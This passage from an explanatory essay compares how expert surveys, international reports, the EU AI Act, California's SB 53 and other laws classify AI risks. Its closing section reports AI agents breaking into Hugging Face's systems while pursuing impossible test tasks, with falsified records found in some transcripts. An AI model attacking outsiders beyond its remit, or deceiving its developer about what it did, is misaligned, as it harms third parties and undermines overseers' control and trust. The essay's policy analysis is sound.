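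The experts rated every risk in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no protections specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In the first scenario, the average estimate of a catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The five with the highest average severity were:

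| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

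Environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent) also stayed above 10 percent with mitigation. All 24 risks stayed above 5 percent.

The experts thought mitigation would help most with competition, cutting the estimated chance of catastrophe by more than half, compared with about 40 percent for concentration of power. Several experts said one reason is that companies with the best models and the most computing power can use them to gain still more. A company's safety team can hardly fix that, so Saeri and colleagues point to competition policy and labour protections.

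The size of these reductions is hard to interpret. The researchers kept the description of mitigation short, so one expert may have imagined mandatory testing and another a voluntary code. Risks with high estimates also had more room to fall. Governments can use the survey as evidence that experts expect protections to help, but not to choose which protections to adopt.

### What a 10 percent chance of catastrophe means

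If a risk could cause several types of harm, the full scale published by MIT FutureTech, which ran the survey, required experts to use the highest level any of them reached. A market crash that cost $150 billion but killed nobody would count as catastrophic, as would a pandemic that killed 100 million people. The result for 18 risks therefore doesn't mean that each has a 10 percent chance of causing a million deaths.

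The financial floor of $100 billion is also low compared with the floor of a million deaths. Treating the two as equivalent implies a value of $100,000 per death, while US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that standard, a million deaths would be about a hundred times worse than the smallest financial catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial floor from $10 billion after pilot tests because some existing risks already cost more than that each year. They acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm.

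The headline figures are averages, and the experts disagreed most about the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose nine experts estimate it at 2 percent and one at 82 percent. The average is 10 percent, although no expert gave an estimate close to that. A register that listed only the average would leave out the disagreement, which matters more to a policymaker.

Nor can readers combine the figures into a total. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

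1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85 percent.

If all 18 catastrophes always happened together, the chance of at least one would be only 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this, but warn that catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI-designed virus could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and competition is a cause of many harms rather than a separate harm.

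Another reason for caution is that the people surveyed specialise in AI risk, some nominated themselves, and they rated the subjects they had chosen to work on. People who think a danger is trivial are unlikely to spend a career studying it. In long-range forecasting, subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate predictions do. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 percent, though the tournaments used much stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

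MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study's results, calls a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks. Two of the frameworks cited in the full study concern dams. Engineers can inspect a dam and study earlier failures, whereas the study describes its percentages as expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The percentages are a good reason to investigate these risks, but a poor basis for protecting people from a risk rated 11 percent and not from one rated 9 percent.

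The order changed when all the experts were asked simply to choose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most popular choice, but it appeared in only 26.8 percent of answers. Excessive reliance on AI ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity. Experts may worry about some harms that the severity scale measures badly, or they may find some risks outside their own fields more memorable.

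The survey also asked who should act. For nearly every risk, experts gave most responsibility to the same two groups: developers of general-purpose models, and governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable. A government that accepted this answer would still have to decide which of its agencies would oversee benefit decisions and which would oversee AI agents.

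All of these judgments came before the agent break-ins of 2026. In the 2025 survey, the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals was about 17 percent without further mitigation and 9 percent with it. We can't tell from the survey how much the events of July would have changed those estimates. If the researchers repeated it every year with the same scale, the changes might be more informative than the percentages.

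### Broader lists

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides eight topics among three groups. It has fewer categories than the MIT repository and does not rank them.

- **Malicious use:** criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

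These groups correspond roughly to different remedies. Police and developers can act against criminals, engineers can reduce malfunctions, and governments can respond to unemployment. But the list also counts loss of control as a malfunction, and engineers who can stop a chatbot from inventing legal cases may be of little help in preventing that.

The February 2026 report concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. Later incidents do not refute this, since people stopped the agents. But an agent that breaks into a company's systems before someone stops it is more serious than most unreliable software, and the report has no category between unreliable software and loss of control.

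Bengio and colleagues aim to summarise evidence and do not recommend particular policies. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may choose a useless or harmful rule, while one that waits may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is worst for new dangers, which helps explain why they leave bias and privacy to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel, in the 2026 edition of their report.

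The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* groups almost all AI risks under a single entry, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". More than 1,300 experts rated the severity of 33 global risks, including wars, inflation and extreme weather. The AI entry ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two time frames.

AI's severity rank for the two years to 2028 does not capture all of its expected harm, because AI also contributes to misinformation and cyber insecurity, which are ranked separately at 2nd and 6th. AI's rank also depends on the wording of the question. According to the World Economic Forum, 4 percent of respondents chose AI when asked which risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. That placed AI 8th, far above its two-year rank for severity.

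The World Economic Forum discusses unemployment, people losing their sense of purpose, military accidents and loss of control under this one heading. AI's rank of 5th therefore doesn't show whether the experts were thinking of unemployment or military accidents. The ranking may help a government divide its attention between AI and other dangers, such as floods, but it doesn't help the government decide how to divide its AI budget.

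The entry also has to concern a global risk, which the World Economic Forum defines as one that would harm a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources. One agency's unfair decisions could ruin thousands of families and still be far too small in scale to qualify.

### Two tracks in European law

Laws have to specify who must act. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does this with one set of rules for uses of AI and another for general-purpose models.

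The rules for uses ban a few practices, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. They also list high-risk uses, including hiring, policing and decisions on public benefits. Companies that supply systems for these uses must manage risks, check their data and make human oversight possible. A European agency that used a tool like Nevada's to decide who receives benefits would almost certainly fall under these rules, even if its model were quite limited.

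The Act's rules for models apply whatever the final use is. Every provider of a general-purpose model must, for example, keep technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which in the Act means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Bengio and colleagues use the same term for the effects of widespread AI use on society, so an official who copied entries from their report into a European register could easily misfile them.

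The Act addresses loss of control mainly through its rules for models. Its introductory text mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply, names four systemic risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Leverage and agentic risks therefore fall under the rules for models, while most application risks fall under separate rules.

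Both tracks can apply to a single product. If a benefits agency used Gemini, Google would have duties for the model, and the agency and its supplier would have duties for the decisions. This split makes sense because Google cannot see every claimant's file and the agency cannot test whether Gemini would help build a weapon. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so neither track covers an AI system that warns of missile attacks.

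Some of the duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 change to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk uses and added new bans (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
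| European Commission's power to fine model providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as benefit decisions | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for models are therefore in force, but most of the rules that would protect benefit claimants are not. This delay is weak evidence that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, because the Commission justified it largely by the lack of technical standards that companies needed to comply. The delay affects claimants in the same way whatever the reason for it, though data protection and discrimination law still apply to their cases.

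### Separate rules for the largest dangers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies only to developers of frontier models. It defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The California law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An accident that killed 60 people could meet this threshold, but the MIT survey would class it as "substantial", the middle of its five levels. The death tolls of events called "catastrophic" in the law and in the survey may therefore differ by a factor of 20,000.

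The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It commits a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This list covers agentic risk better than leverage risk. An unsupervised agent's attack on a power grid would count, but the same attack might not if criminals used a model and supervised each step, however many people died. The distinction makes sense for a law about models that act by themselves, but the harm to hospital patients who lost electricity would be the same.

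The requirement for a single incident excludes harms that accumulate. If ten thousand families lost their benefits in separate decisions, the harm would not qualify, even if a frontier model made every decision. California can cover such harms in other laws, as some states do. Since January 2026, for example, an Illinois law has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers and applicants. A company that sells a general model for hiring may have to follow both kinds of law, with different authorities in charge of each.

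New York's RAISE Act also concentrates on frontier developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer with users in both states will need to judge quickly whether an event meets each state's definition of a reportable incident.

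The UK has sorted AI risks through the remit of an institute rather than through duties in a law. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and directed it towards serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which leaves unfair decisions mainly to other bodies, such as the data protection and equality regulators.

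There is a good case for this division, because building a simulated network that can test the best hacking agents takes skills that an expert on discrimination law is unlikely to have. But one model can create both kinds of risk, and AISI's testers may come across an unfair decision while looking for something else. If they don't report it, nobody responsible for dealing with it will know. AISI also has no general legal power to make a company submit a model, so its access depends on companies' cooperation.

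### Official uses of "superintelligence"

The laws and lists above don't depend on deciding when superintelligence exists. The European and Californian laws instead use computing power, abilities and kinds of harm. American politicians have nevertheless begun to use the word "superintelligence" in official texts.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that works autonomously for long periods on broad objectives, matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and has the potential to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

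Matching people at most tasks is close to what many researchers call AGI and far below Bostrom's standard for superintelligence. The part about escaping control adds a danger to a definition that otherwise describes ability, so a highly capable system that could not change itself would not qualify. Regulators would also struggle to prove that a system could "potentially" do something.

Much of the bill could work despite its vague definition of superintelligence. It would create a testing programme at the US Department of Energy and require developers to take part before releasing an advanced system. A system counts as advanced if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it meets the definition of superintelligence. That definition matters more for what the department would study and report to Congress, where vagueness does less harm.

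On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company could carry out all three without deciding whether any of its systems is superintelligent, so the term in the title has little effect on what the companies promised. Whether they keep the promise will depend largely on the auditors.

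Four days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments can hold talks under different names, but if they later agreed to limit or report work on superintelligence, each would need to know which systems the other meant. The incident channel may be easier to use, because both sides can describe an event such as an attack on a company's network.

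### One break-in, seven schemes

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much the choice of scheme matters. The table shows how the attack fits into each scheme and into the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms.

| Scheme | Where the attack belongs | Who must act | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities or multi-agent risks | Nobody | A single main category would hide the others |
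| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunctions | Nobody | The connection with cyberattacks, listed under malicious use |
| *Global Risks Report 2026* | Adverse outcomes of AI, or cyber insecurity | Nobody | Almost everything specific to the event |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk from a general-purpose model | OpenAI, if the Act covers the unreleased model | Possibly the whole event, if it does not |
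| California's SB 53 | Possibly a "critical safety incident" | OpenAI, if it qualifies | Damage to outsiders that falls below the legal floor |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber and loss-of-control research | Nobody by law | Any power to demand the full records |
| AI Incident Database | One incident, with OpenAI as developer and Hugging Face as the harmed party | Nobody | The scale of the agents' cooperation |

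The MIT repository's questions about causes have two accurate answers for this incident. The agents attacked in pursuit of a goal, which suggests "AI" and "intentional", but people at OpenAI had set impossible tasks by mistake, which suggests "human" and "unintentional". The two answers lead to different fixes. OpenAI could write better tests, or try to train models that do not attack outsiders when a test is bad. If an entry recorded only one cause, OpenAI might neglect the other.

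In Europe, the AI Act may not cover the attack because the agents ran on a model OpenAI had not released. The Act's duties generally begin when a provider puts a model on the European market, and its introductory text exempts some purely internal uses that do not affect people's rights. Companies that sign the code of practice, as OpenAI has, commit to managing systemic risks throughout a model's development and to filing a first report within five days when a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. A regulator could reasonably argue that the reporting deadline applied, but OpenAI could dispute it. The Commission's power to impose fines began about three weeks after the attack.

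California's law deals with internal use more directly, by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. An event counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it meets one of four descriptions, three of which require physical injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

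The falsified records METR found in some of the agents' transcripts could fit that description. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests probably would not apply. It is much harder to say whether small falsifications show a materially greater risk of 50 deaths. If they do not, the law would not require an incident report for an attack by about 700 agents on another company.

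The AI Incident Database avoids these legal questions because it can include an event without proof that anyone broke a rule. Its entries name the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system and the parties harmed, so readers can easily find other incidents involving OpenAI or other attacks on companies that host software. But an entry imposes no duty on anyone, and an attack that a developer stopped and never disclosed would not appear.

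Counting entries would also give a poor picture of the danger, because the attack by hundreds of agents counts as one incident, as might one person's complaint about a chatbot. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) addresses part of the problem by distinguishing AI incidents, which cause harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly do so. Under that distinction, a developer that caught its agents just before they entered Hugging Face would report a hazard rather than an incident, even though the agents' behaviour, and the fault in the test that led to it, might be the same as if it had caught them an hour later.
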